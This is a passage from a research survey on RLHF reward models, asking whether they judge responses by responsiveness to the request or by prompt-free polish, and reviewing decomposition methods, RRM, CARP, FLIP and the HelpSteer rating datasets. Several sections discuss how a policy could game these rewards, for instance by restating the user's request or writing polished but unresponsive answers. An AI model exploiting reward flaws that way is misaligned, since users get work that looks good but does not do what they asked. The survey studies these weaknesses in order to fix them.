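For general requests, the best evidence comes from another measurement by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski. They estimated how much a model's scores changed with human ratings across responses to the same prompt. The constants cancel, as they do in the deletion test. On HelpSteer2, the slope was 0.27 to 0.53 standard deviations of score per standard deviation of rating under the real prompts. It fell to between 0.07 and 0.23 under the generic instruction.

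So these reward models used the request when ranking responses, but to very different degrees. One model's slope fell from 0.53 to 0.07, while another's fell only from 0.30 to 0.23. On the older HelpSteer data, three of the six models had slightly negative slopes under the generic instruction, so they tended to favour the response people had rated lower.

The generic instruction may exaggerate how much the models depend on the request. A detailed answer about laptops is a strange reply to "Please respond.", so the instruction could distort the scores beyond the effect of removing the request. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski acknowledge that the instruction may differ from the inputs the models were trained on. Still, the results make it unlikely that current reward models rank responses by polish alone.

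### The comparisons that matter in RLHF

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during RLHF, the reward model scores only the current policy's responses to the training prompts. A competent policy rarely answers a completely different prompt, so the reward model mostly scores on-topic responses. Tests that compare responses to the same prompt are therefore more relevant than prompt swaps.

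Passing the swap test is still useful, because if a reward model ignored mismatches, a policy could earn high scores by giving the same polished reply to every prompt. But a penalty for unrelated responses wouldn't stop a policy from writing the polished letter to the landlord, since that letter is still about rent. *RRM* (2024) similarly argues that standard training has difficulty separating preferences driven by the prompt from the effects of length and format.

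Small failures of responsiveness should show up in tests where every response is on topic but only one obeys a constraint. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test for reward models, has a section called Precise Instruction Following, with constraints such as "Answer without the letter u". Another section, Focus, tests whether reward models recognise good, on-topic answers to general questions. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes both sections as giving one correct response and three rejected ones for each prompt, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

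Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran their six reward models on these sections too:

| Reward model | Own prompt beats four random ones | Focus | Precise Instruction Following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 99% | 96% | 49% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 94% | 41% |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | 88% | 51% | 36% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 99% | 73% | 42% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 99% | 97% | 46% |
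| DPA-Mistral-7B | 94% | 75% | 30% |

Even the models that almost never mistook a random prompt for the right one picked the correct response less than half the time when the prompt gave a precise instruction. The scores are lower than they would be in pairwise tests because the correct response has to beat all three others. If the three comparisons were independent, scores of 30% and 49% would mean winning each comparison about 67% and 79% of the time. Those rates are well above chance, but they leave a policy many opportunities to earn a higher score with a response that breaks the user's instructions.

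## Methods that isolate the part of the reward that depends on the request

Developers could ask annotators new questions to catch small failures of responsiveness. Several research groups have taken the cheaper approach of keeping the existing preference labels and using calculation or extra training examples to make the reward depend more on the request.

Mao and colleagues split the reward into a prompt-free part and a prompt-related part. Three other methods, RRM, CARP and FLIP, have a similar goal but don't compute the split. None of the four uses human judgments of whether a response did what the user wanted, so each relies on a substitute.

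### Why a reward model can fit its labels without the prompt

Suppose an annotator, given the tenant's request, chose the clumsy message over the polished letter. Those two texts almost certainly appear together nowhere else in the dataset, so a reward model that scores the message above the letter under every prompt fits this label as well as a model that uses the request. The same is true of nearly every other pair, because there are vastly more possible responses than any dataset can hold. To rule out a reward that ignores the prompt, the dataset would need the same pair under two prompts with opposite labels.

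A prompt-blind model can predict preferences without memorising the pairs. *RRM* gives the example of a dataset in which the preferred response is longer 80% of the time, so a model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. The paper also proves that if such a feature rises and falls exactly with how well responses meet the request, ordinary training can't determine which of the two drove the annotators' choices. Real correlations are weaker, but they leave some of the same ambiguity.

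This argument shows only that training permits a reward that ignores the prompt. To see what happens in practice, Mao and colleagues examined QRM-Llama3-8B, a strong public reward model, on two of the datasets used to train it. For each pair of responses, they calculated the reward gap under the real prompt and then under prompts drawn at random from the same dataset. With the random prompts, the gaps stayed centred near their original values.

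When the original prompt is replaced with a random one, both responses are normally completely irrelevant to it, so any remaining gap between their scores must come mostly from the responses themselves. The models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested varied widely in how much they relied on the request, so other models may behave differently.

### Splitting the reward gap

Mao and colleagues assume that the gap between two responses under a prompt x is a sum:

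gap(x) = prompt-related gap(x) + d

Here d is the prompt-free gap, which is the same for every prompt. Many values of d would satisfy this equation, so the method adds two requirements from information theory. The prompt-related part should carry no information about which response the model favours overall, and it should otherwise be as informative as possible. The second requirement excludes a useless solution in which the prompt-related part always favours the same response.

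They prove that both requirements hold when the prompt-related part, taken across all plausible prompts, favours neither response:

average over plausible prompts of σ(gap(x) − d) = 1/2

The symbol σ is the logistic function, which turns a gap into a probability of winning. In other words, d is the amount to subtract from every gap so that each response wins half the time on average. A computer can find it as follows:

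1. Score both responses under each plausible prompt and calculate the gaps.
2. Choose a range wide enough to contain d.
3. Try the midpoint of the range as d and calculate the average probability of winning. If it is above one half, d is too low, so keep the upper half of the range. Otherwise keep the lower half.
4. Repeat until the range is very small.

This always works because raising d always lowers the average. Suppose the gaps are +2, +1 and −1 under three equally likely prompts, and the search starts with the range from −2 to 2:

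| Trial value of d | Average probability of winning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.627 | Raise d |
| 1 | 0.450 | Lower d |
| 0.5 | 0.541 | Raise d |
| 0.75 | 0.496 | Lower d |

The search converges to about 0.73. Subtracting this from each gap leaves prompt-related gaps of 1.27, 0.27 and −1.73. The model therefore generally scores the first response slightly higher, and the first prompt widens that gap while the third reverses it.

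A plain average of the three gaps would give 0.67, which is close, but a rare, extreme gap can badly distort an average. In an example from Mao and colleagues, one response leads by a million points under one prompt in a thousand and trails by one point under all the others. Its average lead is about 999 points, although it loses 99.9% of the time. The logistic function prevents this because even a huge lead can't count for more than a win with 100% probability. Their method gives a d of about −1.

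### Which prompts count as plausible

In principle, each prompt's weight should reflect how likely it was to produce both responses. A developer who generated the responses with an available language model can calculate this from the model's probabilities. For other datasets, Mao and colleagues approximate the weights by giving the real prompt a fixed weight and dividing the rest equally among randomly sampled prompts.

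The results depend heavily on how the prompts are weighted. Suppose the first prompt in the example is the real one and gets 80% of the weight, with 10% for each of the others. Then d rises from 0.73 to about 1.70, and the prompt-related gap under the real prompt falls from 1.27 to 0.30. If the real prompt gets all the weight, d equals the whole gap and the prompt-related gap is zero. Mao and colleagues defend this extreme as a pessimistic choice, because a preference seen under only one prompt might not depend on the prompt at all.

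Depending on a setting, the same model's rewards can therefore appear mostly dependent on the prompt or mostly independent of it. This makes d more useful for comparing pairs with one another than for measuring how much of a model's reward depends on the request. Mao and colleagues also acknowledge that real rewards may not be a simple sum of two parts, so they don't use the prompt-related part as a score.

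### Training on pairs with small prompt-free gaps

Instead, they use d to decide which pairs to train on. d is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's, so a large positive d means the model favours the chosen response whatever the prompt. At each step, they calculate d for a sample of pairs and split the values into a low and a high group. The model trains on pairs whose d is below a running average of the boundary between the groups. Pairs above it return to the pool and can be reconsidered a limited number of times.

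Suppose the model already scores polished writing higher. If the annotator chose the polished letter, d is large and the method postpones the pair, because training on it would mostly strengthen that preference. If the annotator chose the clumsy message, d is negative and the model trains on the pair, which either weakens the preference for polish or teaches the model something about the request. The method gives priority to labels that go against the model's general preferences, without anyone having to identify those preferences in advance.

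Mao and colleagues first tried this on two artificial datasets, using models with about 1 billion parameters. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. In RewardBench, a reward model picks the better of two responses, so guessing scores 50%.

In the length-biased dataset, the chosen response was the longer one in 80% of pairs. With ordinary training, the model quickly came to prefer longer responses regardless of the prompt, and it scored 50.6% on RewardBench. Prioritizing pairs with small gaps in prompt-free reward raised the score to 55.8%.

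The adversarial-prompt dataset adds copies of half the original pairs, with the labels reversed and the prompts changed to justify the reversal. If annotators had preferred the longer response, for example, the new prompt also asked for a response "as short as possible". A model that ignores the prompt must get either the original or the copy wrong. Even so, ordinary training produced a strong preference, regardless of the prompt, for the responses that annotators had originally rejected, and accuracy on RewardBench was 46.4%. The new method reached 51.6%, which recovered most of the accuracy lost by adding the reversed copies but did not exceed the 52.0% from training on the original pairs alone.

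These scores are all close to guessing, so the artificial tests are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its practical value. The standard experiments are more persuasive. Mao and colleagues trained larger models on 300,000 pairs from a mixture of public datasets. Accuracy rose from 72% to 82% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 66% to 75% for a 7-billion-parameter model. These are averages over three runs, which differed by only a few points.

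Part of the improvement may come simply from concentrating on difficult examples, because pairs with small prompt-free gaps are often pairs that the model still gets wrong. Comparing the method with one that favours pairs with small total gaps would show how much the decomposition adds.

### Adding responses borrowed from other prompts

*RRM* changes the training data by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts. Three rules supply the labels:

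- If both responses belong to the prompt, the annotator's choice wins.
- If only one belongs to the prompt, that one wins.
- If neither does, they tie.

If the request were for a goldfish poem, the polished letter to the landlord would score lower than even a bad poem. Its polish would not raise its score, so it would tie with a badly written cover letter.

The rules yield 14 new examples for each original pair. The researchers first trained an ordinary reward model, ran it on half of the new examples and kept those it got noticeably wrong. Adding these to the 700,000 original pairs gave 2.4 million examples. A 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, although its accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The researchers suggest that superficial features matter less in mathematics and coding.

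They also trained policies with each reward model and had a language model compare the policies' responses with GPT-4's. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. The unadjusted win rate rose only from 41.1% to 43.3%, while the average response became more than a quarter shorter. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that adding comparisons with borrowed responses is effective.

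Leaving out the ties made little difference, with an adjusted win rate of 51.7%. Most of the benefit therefore came from teaching the model to prefer a prompt's own response to one borrowed from another prompt. Teaching it not to reward polish in off-topic responses seems to have added little.

In another test, the researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of each preferred response in the training data with a 10% chance. They then added the same phrase to some of a policy's responses at random and used each reward model to select the best response. The reward model trained with borrowed responses selected responses with the phrase less often than the ordinary reward model did.

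The polished letter is harder to catch. It belongs to the tenant's prompt, so the rules rank it above any borrowed response. The researchers assume that even a rejected response is acceptable for its own prompt. If annotators tend to choose polished responses, a reward model could satisfy all three rules by rewarding polish only in on-topic responses, and it would still prefer the letter to the clumsy message.

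### Recovering the request from the response

Another approach relies on the idea that a response that does what the user asked should reveal what the user asked. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) present a method called CARP, which trains a small decoder to predict a numerical representation of the prompt's meaning from a representation of the response. Each of the 20,000 training prompts has four responses from different sources. These responses differ in style, so the decoder should learn to ignore it. The decoder's prediction error is then used to measure how poorly a response matches the request.

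One test of the decoder used 300 good responses that a language model had rewritten to be longer or more flattering without changing the facts. The decoder gave the original a lower error than the rewrite 87.7% of the time. But when it compared responses that annotators had chosen with ones they had rejected, it was right only 48.7% of the time, no better than guessing.

Lu and colleagues take the second result as a sign that the decoder measures something human labels don't contain. The decoder may instead detect padding but be unable to tell which of two ordinary responses does the task better. Hosking and colleagues found that annotators penalise unresponsive answers, so a good measure of responsiveness should predict at least some of the annotators' choices.

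CARP adds the error to the reward model's training loss:

−log σ( (r₁ − r₂) + k(s₁ − s₂) )

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, s₁ and s₂ are their decoder errors, and k sets the effect's strength. If the chosen response has the lower error, the model needs a larger reward gap to reach the same loss, so it learns more from the pair. If the chosen response has the higher error, the model learns less. With a perfect fit, the final reward would be the ordinary reward minus k times the error. CARP thus includes a separate signal about the request in the single score, with a fixed weight.

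With CARP, a 9-billion-parameter model ranked 86.8% of RewardBench pairs correctly, compared with 83.2% for ordinary training and 85.9% for RRM. With a 2-billion-parameter model, RRM did better than CARP, 75.5% to 74.5%.

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) introduces FLIP, which compares words instead of numerical representations. FLIP gives a small language model a response and asks it to infer the instruction. The reward is the F1 score between the inferred instruction and the real one. This is twice the number of words they share, divided by their combined length, not counting "a", "an" and "the".

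Suppose the tenant typed "Write a two-sentence message telling my landlord that the rent will be three days late." The inferred instructions might be:

| Response | Inferred instruction | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clumsy message | Write a message telling a landlord that the rent will be three days late. | 0.92 |
| Message with the wrong number of days | Write a message telling a landlord that the rent will be five days late. | 0.83 |
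| Polished letter | Write a polite letter asking a landlord to discuss a flexible payment arrangement. | 0.17 |

The polished letter scores poorly, as it should. But giving the wrong number of days lowers the score by only 0.09, and a five-sentence message with the right news could easily get the same 0.92 as the two-sentence one.

Results on RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%, show a similar pattern. Averaged over 13 models with up to 8 billion parameters, FLIP scored 59.6% on Focus, which tests for on-topic answers, but only 23.3% on Precise Instruction Following. The best method that asked the same models to judge responses directly scored 27.3% on Focus. Part of that difference comes from judges that gave no usable verdict. Counting only usable outputs, FLIP scored 61% on Focus and the best judging method scored 41%, while the two scored about the same on Precise Instruction Following.

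FLIP's main advantage is that it needs no preference labels. Where a trained reward model is available, it does better than FLIP. Wang and colleagues list one with 1.7 billion parameters that scores 88.5% on Focus and 44.4% on precise instructions.

### Do these methods catch polished but unresponsive answers?

Chat Hard, one of RewardBench's four categories, consists mostly of items from LLMBar, which pairs a response that follows the instruction with one that doesn't but often reads better. Of the four categories, it most closely matches the choice between the clumsy message and the polished letter. The table shows percent accuracy on Chat Hard and two other categories before and after applying each method.

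| Experiment | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority for small prompt-free gaps (8B model) | 50 → 59 | 67 → 81 | 78 → 89 |
| RRM, original experiment (9B) | 52 → 66 | 79 → 84 | 95 → 91 |
| RRM, repeated for comparison with small-gap training (8B) | 50 → 56 | 67 → 75 | 78 → 82 |
| RRM, repeated for comparison with CARP (9B) | 63 → 68 | 90 → 81 | 83 → 91 |
| CARP (9B) | 63 → 69 | 90 → 88 | 83 → 90 |

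Chat Hard scores rose in all five experiments, by 5 to 14 points. Safety and reasoning scores rose in some experiments and fell in others, even for the same method, perhaps because the researchers who repeated RRM used different data or had to adapt it to a different kind of reward model. The consistent gain on Chat Hard is the best evidence that making rewards depend more on the prompt helps with responsiveness.

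Even with these gains, the best model gets almost a third of the Chat Hard pairs wrong. In the length-biased experiment with the smallest models, Chat Hard accuracy rose only from 30% to 31%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the figures may be inflated, because Lu and colleagues tuned the strength of CARP's penalty on RewardBench itself.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether reward models detect slight drift from the question. They lengthened good responses in two ways, one that stayed on topic and one that drifted slightly. The ordinary 9-billion-parameter reward model scored the on-topic version higher 50% of the time, no better than chance. With CARP, the figure was 64%.

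### Rewarding responses that restate the request

If the reward depends on recovering the request from the response, a policy might learn to repeat the request. The polished letter could open with "You asked for a message saying that the rent will be three days late" and continue as before. FLIP might then infer the right instruction even though the tenant still couldn't send the letter.

Wang and colleagues looked for this after using FLIP to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. They examined its responses to a set of prompts with precise constraints:

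| Type of repetition | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt, word for word | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Part of the prompt, word for word | 29.3% | 20.3% |
| Paraphrase of the prompt | 34.3% | 35.3% |

Training with FLIP didn't make the policy repeat its prompts more. This suggests that the language model infers the instruction from the whole response rather than just copying a sentence that looks like one. The policy also got better at following instructions: its score on a test with constraints that a program can check rose from 75.4% to 81.3%, compared with 78.0% when the same small model judged responses directly.

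This result is reassuring, but it comes from one policy and one training run, and the incentive to restate the request remains. When the researchers inserted a paraphrase of the instruction into a rejected response, FLIP's accuracy fell, though it stayed above that of the judging methods under attacks aimed at those methods. They leave defences to future work. A policy that trained for longer, or restated prompts more often from the start, might still learn to exploit this incentive. CARP could in principle have the same weakness, because a restated request might also help its decoder.

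Like a restatement, a refusal such as "I can't help you write to your landlord about late rent" makes the request easy to guess without fulfilling it. But refusing can be the right response to a harmful request, and a good refusal may look like a poor match. Wang and colleagues therefore exclude safety prompts from their tests. For the same reason, Lu and colleagues switch off their penalty when the rejected response matches the prompt much better than the chosen one. They also warn that CARP may reward answers that are on topic but false.

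### Is prompt-free reward a prejudice?

Mao and colleagues describe a large prompt-free gap as a sign of "strong prejudice". That description is fair for their length-biased dataset, because they added the bias themselves. But they acknowledge that in ordinary datasets the prompt-free part may not correspond to any particular feature, so it could include both good and bad reasons for preferring a response.

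Suppose two messages tell the landlord that the rent will be three days late, one in good English and the other in broken English. The first should score higher, and most of the difference is prompt-free because good English is better under almost any request. But FLIP would probably infer the same instruction from both messages and score them equally.

The other three methods are less drastic. RRM keeps the annotator's choice between the two messages, and CARP adds its penalty to an ordinary reward that can still favour good English. Mao and colleagues' method trains on such pairs until the model clearly scores good English higher, then gives those pairs lower priority. The final score still contains both parts of the reward.

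Lu and colleagues' results suggest that reducing the influence of prompt-free reward has a drawback. As they strengthened the penalty on their 2-billion-parameter model, accuracy on Chat Hard rose from 55% to 63%, but accuracy on RewardBench's easier chat comparisons fell from 98% to 93%. Dou and colleagues similarly found that pushing a reward model to focus too much on the conversation made the resulting policy worse.

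So developers probably shouldn't remove prompt-free reward altogether. They need to know which prompt-free preferences users share, such as a liking for clear sentences, and which would lead a reward model to choose the polished letter. A reward model's scores can show that a preference holds under many prompts, but not whether users share it.

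## Datasets that rate responses on several attributes

Since at least 2020, developers have had annotators rate several qualities of a response separately. OpenAI did not use its early ratings to train its reward models. NVIDIA trained reward models on the ratings in its HelpSteer datasets, but none of those ratings covers responsiveness alone.

### Ratings that stayed out of the reward

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI had annotators rate summaries of Reddit posts on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, using a seven-point scale. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) defines four axes with the same names. A coherent summary is easy to understand "when read on its own". An accurate one matches the post, and one with good coverage includes the post's main information. Overall quality can include all three and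 anything else that seems important.

By these definitions, coherence is mostly a measure of general response quality. Coverage is close to responsiveness, because the request is to convey what matters in the post. But OpenAI used the ratings only for evaluation. It trained the reward model on comparisons between summaries, which annotators made under separate instructions.

A year later, for *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI told annotators to consider coverage, accuracy and coherence when comparing summaries, and to judge coherence while "ignoring the passage". The three criteria could now influence the reward model, but only through a single choice that didn't show which criterion had decided it.

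InstructGPT's labelling form came closer to separating responsiveness from general quality, because annotators used it to record failures to follow the instruction separately from their overall quality rating. Ouyang and colleagues likewise left these records out of reward training, but a developer could compare them with the rankings to count how often annotators ranked a response that failed the instruction above one that followed it.

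### HelpSteer's five attributes

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, objected that preference datasets don't specify what makes one response more helpful than another, so a model trained on them may learn to favour long responses. NVIDIA therefore had about 200 annotators rate 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes, with one annotator per response. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used the same attributes for 21,362 responses from a wider range of models, with about 1,000 annotators in total and at least three per response.

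| Attribute | What annotators rated | Agreement at first | Agreement in final data | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | How well the response gives the user what they wanted | 0.47 | 0.79 | | |
| Correctness | Whether it is accurate, complete and does the task | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | Whether it is clear, consistent and free of repetition | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
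| Complexity | How advanced its language is | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | How long and detailed it is for this request | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

The agreement figures are for HelpSteer2. Like Hosking and colleagues' measure, they correct for chance, but they also count large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

Agreement rose partly because NVIDIA clarified the guidelines for difficult cases, such as prompts with unclear instructions. But NVIDIA also removed annotators who often disagreed with others, kept only the three most similar sets of ratings for each response, and dropped about 10% of samples because their helpfulness ratings still differed too much. In all, it excluded about half of the annotations, so the final figures overstate how well people agree.

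Annotators at first agreed least on coherence, probably because almost all the responses were coherent. The average rating was 3.64 out of 4, which left few real differences to agree about. The narrow range also limits how strongly coherence can correlate with helpfulness, so the correlation of 0.50 doesn't mean that users would tolerate unclear writing.

### Which attribute absorbs responsiveness

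The HelpSteer2 guidelines call helpfulness the "overall quality rating" but define its levels by how well the response fits the request. A 4 means the response is completely aligned with the spirit of the prompt, and a 0 means it missed the essence of what the user wanted. Correctness covers both factual accuracy and whether the response includes everything the instruction requires. A response gets 0 for correctness if all its information is false or if it addresses the wrong task.

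Responsiveness is therefore spread over two attributes, and each also measures something else. The polished letter to the landlord contains no false statements, but it would deserve a low correctness rating because it never says that the rent will be late. A message that fulfilled the request but cited a made-up law about late rent might get the same rating. The annotation form had checkboxes for incorrect, irrelevant and missing information, which would distinguish the two cases, but the reward model learned from the five ratings and not from the checkboxes.

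The guidelines' own examples don't always separate helpfulness from correctness in the same way. One prompt asks whether a paragraph contains religious comments, "Yes or No". The answer "No" gets 4 on both attributes, while the answer "There are no religious comments in the paragraph." gets 4 for correctness but only 3 for helpfulness. Another prompt asks for a list about eczema with a plus sign before each item. A response that uses hyphens and breaks off mid-word gets 3 on both attributes.

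Verbosity also depends on the request. Annotators could rate one response as verbose and another of the same length as succinct if the prompts called for different amounts of detail. Only coherence and complexity can be judged almost entirely from the response itself.

In the original HelpSteer data, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together explained 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness. Correctness alone explained 72.7% (a correlation of 0.8525). Coherence correlated fairly strongly with helpfulness but added almost nothing once correctness was known. Either unclear responses also tended to be wrong or incomplete, or annotators had already taken clarity into account when they rated correctness.

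### An instruction-following rating from GPT-4

*UltraFeedback* (2023) includes the instruction-following rating that HelpSteer lacks, but a language model, GPT-4, supplied it. GPT-4 also rated responses on helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. For instruction following, it assessed whether the response met the goal of the task and any restrictions on style, format or method. The scale runs from 1 for an irrelevant response to 5 for one that meets every requirement, so the polished letter should get a low rating however well it reads.

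GPT-4 may not apply the scale reliably. On LLMBar's adversarial items, it chose the response that followed the instruction only 73% of the time, although it might do better if asked directly about instruction following. Wang and colleagues chose not to use GPT-4 for HelpSteer, partly because they found its ratings hard to trust without human checks.

Other developers then merged the separate ratings. One conversion of UltraFeedback into preference pairs averages each response's four ratings, labels the response with the highest average as preferred, and picks the rejected response at random from the rest. A reward model trained on these pairs does not receive the instruction-following rating.

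### Ratings compared with preferences

Reward models trained on ratings are usually hard to compare with ones trained on preferences because the datasets contain different prompts and responses. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) removed this problem in *HelpSteer2-Preference* by releasing preferences for the HelpSteer2 responses. Annotators rated both responses on every attribute, then chose the better one, recorded how much better it was and explained the choice.

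NVIDIA also told the annotators how to settle trade-offs. Instruction following came first, followed by correctness, formatting and clarity. Formatting meant only formatting that the user hadn't requested. Annotators could call a response "slightly better" only if both responses were equal on instruction following and correctness. Under these rules, the clumsy message should beat the polished letter by more than a slight margin, even though the final label is a single preference.

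Preference strength correlated closely (0.90) with the difference in the earlier helpfulness ratings. But annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, so the comparisons contained some finer distinctions than the ratings did.

The researchers trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and tested them on RewardBench, whose Chat Hard category consists mostly of LLMBar items.

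| Training data and method | Overall | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings on all five attributes | 92.4% | 85.5% |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0% | 84.2% |
| Preferences, ordinary Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5% | 80.3% |
| Preferences, with strong preferences counting more | 92.7% | 83.5% |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then weighted preferences | 93.7% | 85.7% |

In the fourth row, the loss for each pair is multiplied by 1, 2 or 3, depending on the strength of the preference. This weighting removed most of the performance gap between preferences and ratings, which suggests that ordinary preference labels do worse partly because they omit how much better one response is than the other.

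Training on the other four attributes as well as helpfulness raised accuracy on Chat Hard by 1.3 points but lowered the overall score by 0.6. Differences this small give little reason to collect five ratings instead of one. The experiment doesn't settle whether a responsiveness rating would help, because responsiveness wasn't one of the five attributes.

Careful data collection seems to matter more than the number of attributes. HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 have the same five attributes, but HelpSteer2 has more annotators per response, stricter filtering and more varied responses. In the HelpSteer2 experiments, Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of 70-billion-parameter model on each dataset. The HelpSteer2 model scored 80.3% on Chat Hard, while the HelpSteer model scored 59.7%, about the same as one trained on Open Assistant, a crowdsourced dataset.

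NVIDIA went back to collecting overall preferences for its next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Annotators recorded the strength of each preference, as before, and justified it in one or two sentences. More than 6,400 annotators judged 40,476 pairs of responses, including some for programming tasks and some from conversations in 13 languages other than English.

Reward models trained on a good overall label were still sensitive to style. The researchers tested them on pairs in which one response contained a deliberately inserted error. A model trained on the English-language parts of the dataset preferred the correct response 84.6% of the time when both responses were concise, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong one was longer. For a model trained on the multilingual part, accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Both models were trained on the same form of label, so the difference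 must come from something else about the data, such as the prompts or the annotators.

### Reasons that annotators give

The written explanations in HelpSteer2-Preference seem to offer an easier way to find out why annotators made each choice. Wang and colleagues had a language model check one explanation per pair for 24 possible factors. According to the model, annotators discussed factors close to the HelpSteer attributes in 90.1% of explanations, style in 5.9%, and sycophancy, such as agreeing with the user's opinions, in 1.4%. The researchers took this as a sign that annotators had focused on substance.

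But the 90.1% includes both qualities that a separate responsiveness score would need to distinguish, because relevance to the prompt and good writing both count as close to HelpSteer's attributes. Annotators mentioned the two about equally often, relevance in 36.7% of explanations and good writing in 38.0%. The 5.9% for "style" covers only traits such as being friendly, funny or persuasive, so it doesn't show that good writing rarely influenced the choice.

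The counts also depend on the method. A keyword search found terms related to helpfulness in 11.0% of explanations, while the language model detected a discussion of helpfulness in 77.5%. The model only checked whether an explanation discussed a factor. If an annotator wrote that the letter was better written but didn't do the task, the explanation would count as discussing good writing, even though the quality of the writing hadn't decided the choice.

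Even a perfect count would show only which reasons the annotators gave. They knew the official order of priorities and had just rated both responses on the five attributes, so they could justify any choice in those terms. They may also have been unaware of some influences on their choices. Only 0.3% of explanations mention an authoritative tone, yet Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers noticed fewer factual errors in assertive responses. An annotator who missed an error for that reason would presumably call the response accurate.

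The order of the responses could be another unmentioned influence. Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, but the researchers also suggest that the response people read last may make a stronger impression.

Training on the explanations didn't improve accuracy either. A model trained to write an explanation before naming the better response scored 88.1% on RewardBench, while one trained only to name the better response scored 90.0%. Writing an explanation is a harder task, so this is weak evidence that the stated reasons were wrong. Experiments that change only one feature of a response are better evidence about causes.

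### Reward models with one output per attribute

A reward model trained on ratings can have a separate output for each attribute. The HelpSteer2 model ends in a layer with five outputs, and training minimises the squared difference between each output and the corresponding human rating. To use the model in training a policy, NVIDIA combined three of them:

score = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

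The researchers chose these weights because they best separated good responses from bad ones in RewardBench. For the benchmark itself, they also added 0.55 times complexity and subtracted 0.4 times verbosity. An advantage of separate outputs is that a developer who suspects annotators overvalue long responses can explicitly penalize length.

Suppose the clumsy message to the landlord gets 3 for helpfulness, 4 for correctness and 2 for coherence, while the polished letter gets 1, 1 and 4. Under the formula, the message scores 6.05 and the letter 3.25, because two of the three attributes include responsiveness. But if the letter's polish led annotators to give it 3 for both helpfulness and correctness, it would score 6.15, more than the message. Separate outputs therefore protect against polish only if it doesn't affect annotators' ratings of the other attributes.

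ArmoRM, released in 2024, has 19 outputs, including HelpSteer's five attributes. A small additional network sets the weight of each output based on the prompt. In principle, this lets polish count for more in a poem than in a message about rent, which fixed weights don't allow. It also makes the combined score harder to interpret, because the network can learn to give little weight to outputs that don't work well.

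An informal audit in 2026 tested whether ArmoRM's outputs measure what their names suggest. On 800 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators made one overall choice, only one of the 19 outputs favoured the preferred response at least 65% of the time. On RewardBench, where each group of pairs tests a particular ability, 17 did. The HH-RLHF result isn't good evidence that the outputs are mislabelled, because an accurate verbosity output, for example, should score the longer response higher whether or not people prefer it.

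A more direct test used pairs of responses from HelpSteer2 whose ratings differed by at least two points on one attribute and by at most one point on the others. The verbosity output correctly ranked 95% of the pairs that differed mainly in verbosity. The complexity output correctly ranked 86% of the pairs that differed mainly in complexity, but there were only 35 of them. The helpfulness, correctness and coherence outputs each ranked between 64% and 67% of their pairs correctly. Human ratings of helpfulness and correctness rarely differ much from each other, so the pairs in which they do may contain many rating errors. Still, the outputs most relevant to responsiveness were much less distinct than the verbosity output.

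An experiment in the original *HelpSteer* paper suggests the same. Wang and colleagues trained a language model to write responses that matched requested ratings, then repeated the training with one attribute left out each time. The model wrote the simplest language when trained without the complexity ratings and the shortest responses when trained without the verbosity ratings. But leaving out correctness lowered the score on a truthfulness test only from 0.561 to 0.547, while leaving out coherence, complexity or verbosity lowered it further, to between 0.522 and 0.538. These were single training runs with rough measures, so the order may be partly due to chance, but the results provide no evidence that the correctness ratings had a special connection to truth.

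### Halo effect or real dependence?

The correlation of 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness could have several causes. False or incomplete answers are less helpful. NVIDIA also defined both attributes partly by whether the response did the task, so they would overlap even if every annotator were perfect. Finally, a halo effect may have linked the two ratings.

The agreement figures help to narrow this down. If two ratings have independent errors, their correlation can't exceed

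√(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

even if the underlying qualities are identical. Reliability here is the share of the variation in a rating that comes from the response and not from the person rating it, and agreement between annotators gives a rough estimate of it. The original HelpSteer had one annotator per response, so nobody could measure agreement. But even if its annotators were as consistent as those in HelpSteer2 became after NVIDIA improved the process, with agreement of about 0.71 on both attributes, the limit would be about 0.71. The correlation in HelpSteer was 0.85.

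So at least some of that correlation probably comes from the annotators. Those who rated a response's helpfulness too generously also tended to rate its correctness generously. This is consistent with a halo effect, but an annotator could also have misread the request and judged both attributes based on that misreading. HelpSteer2 reduces the influence of any one person's impressions by combining three people's judgments into its final ratings, but averaging would not remove a preference for polished writing that the annotators share.

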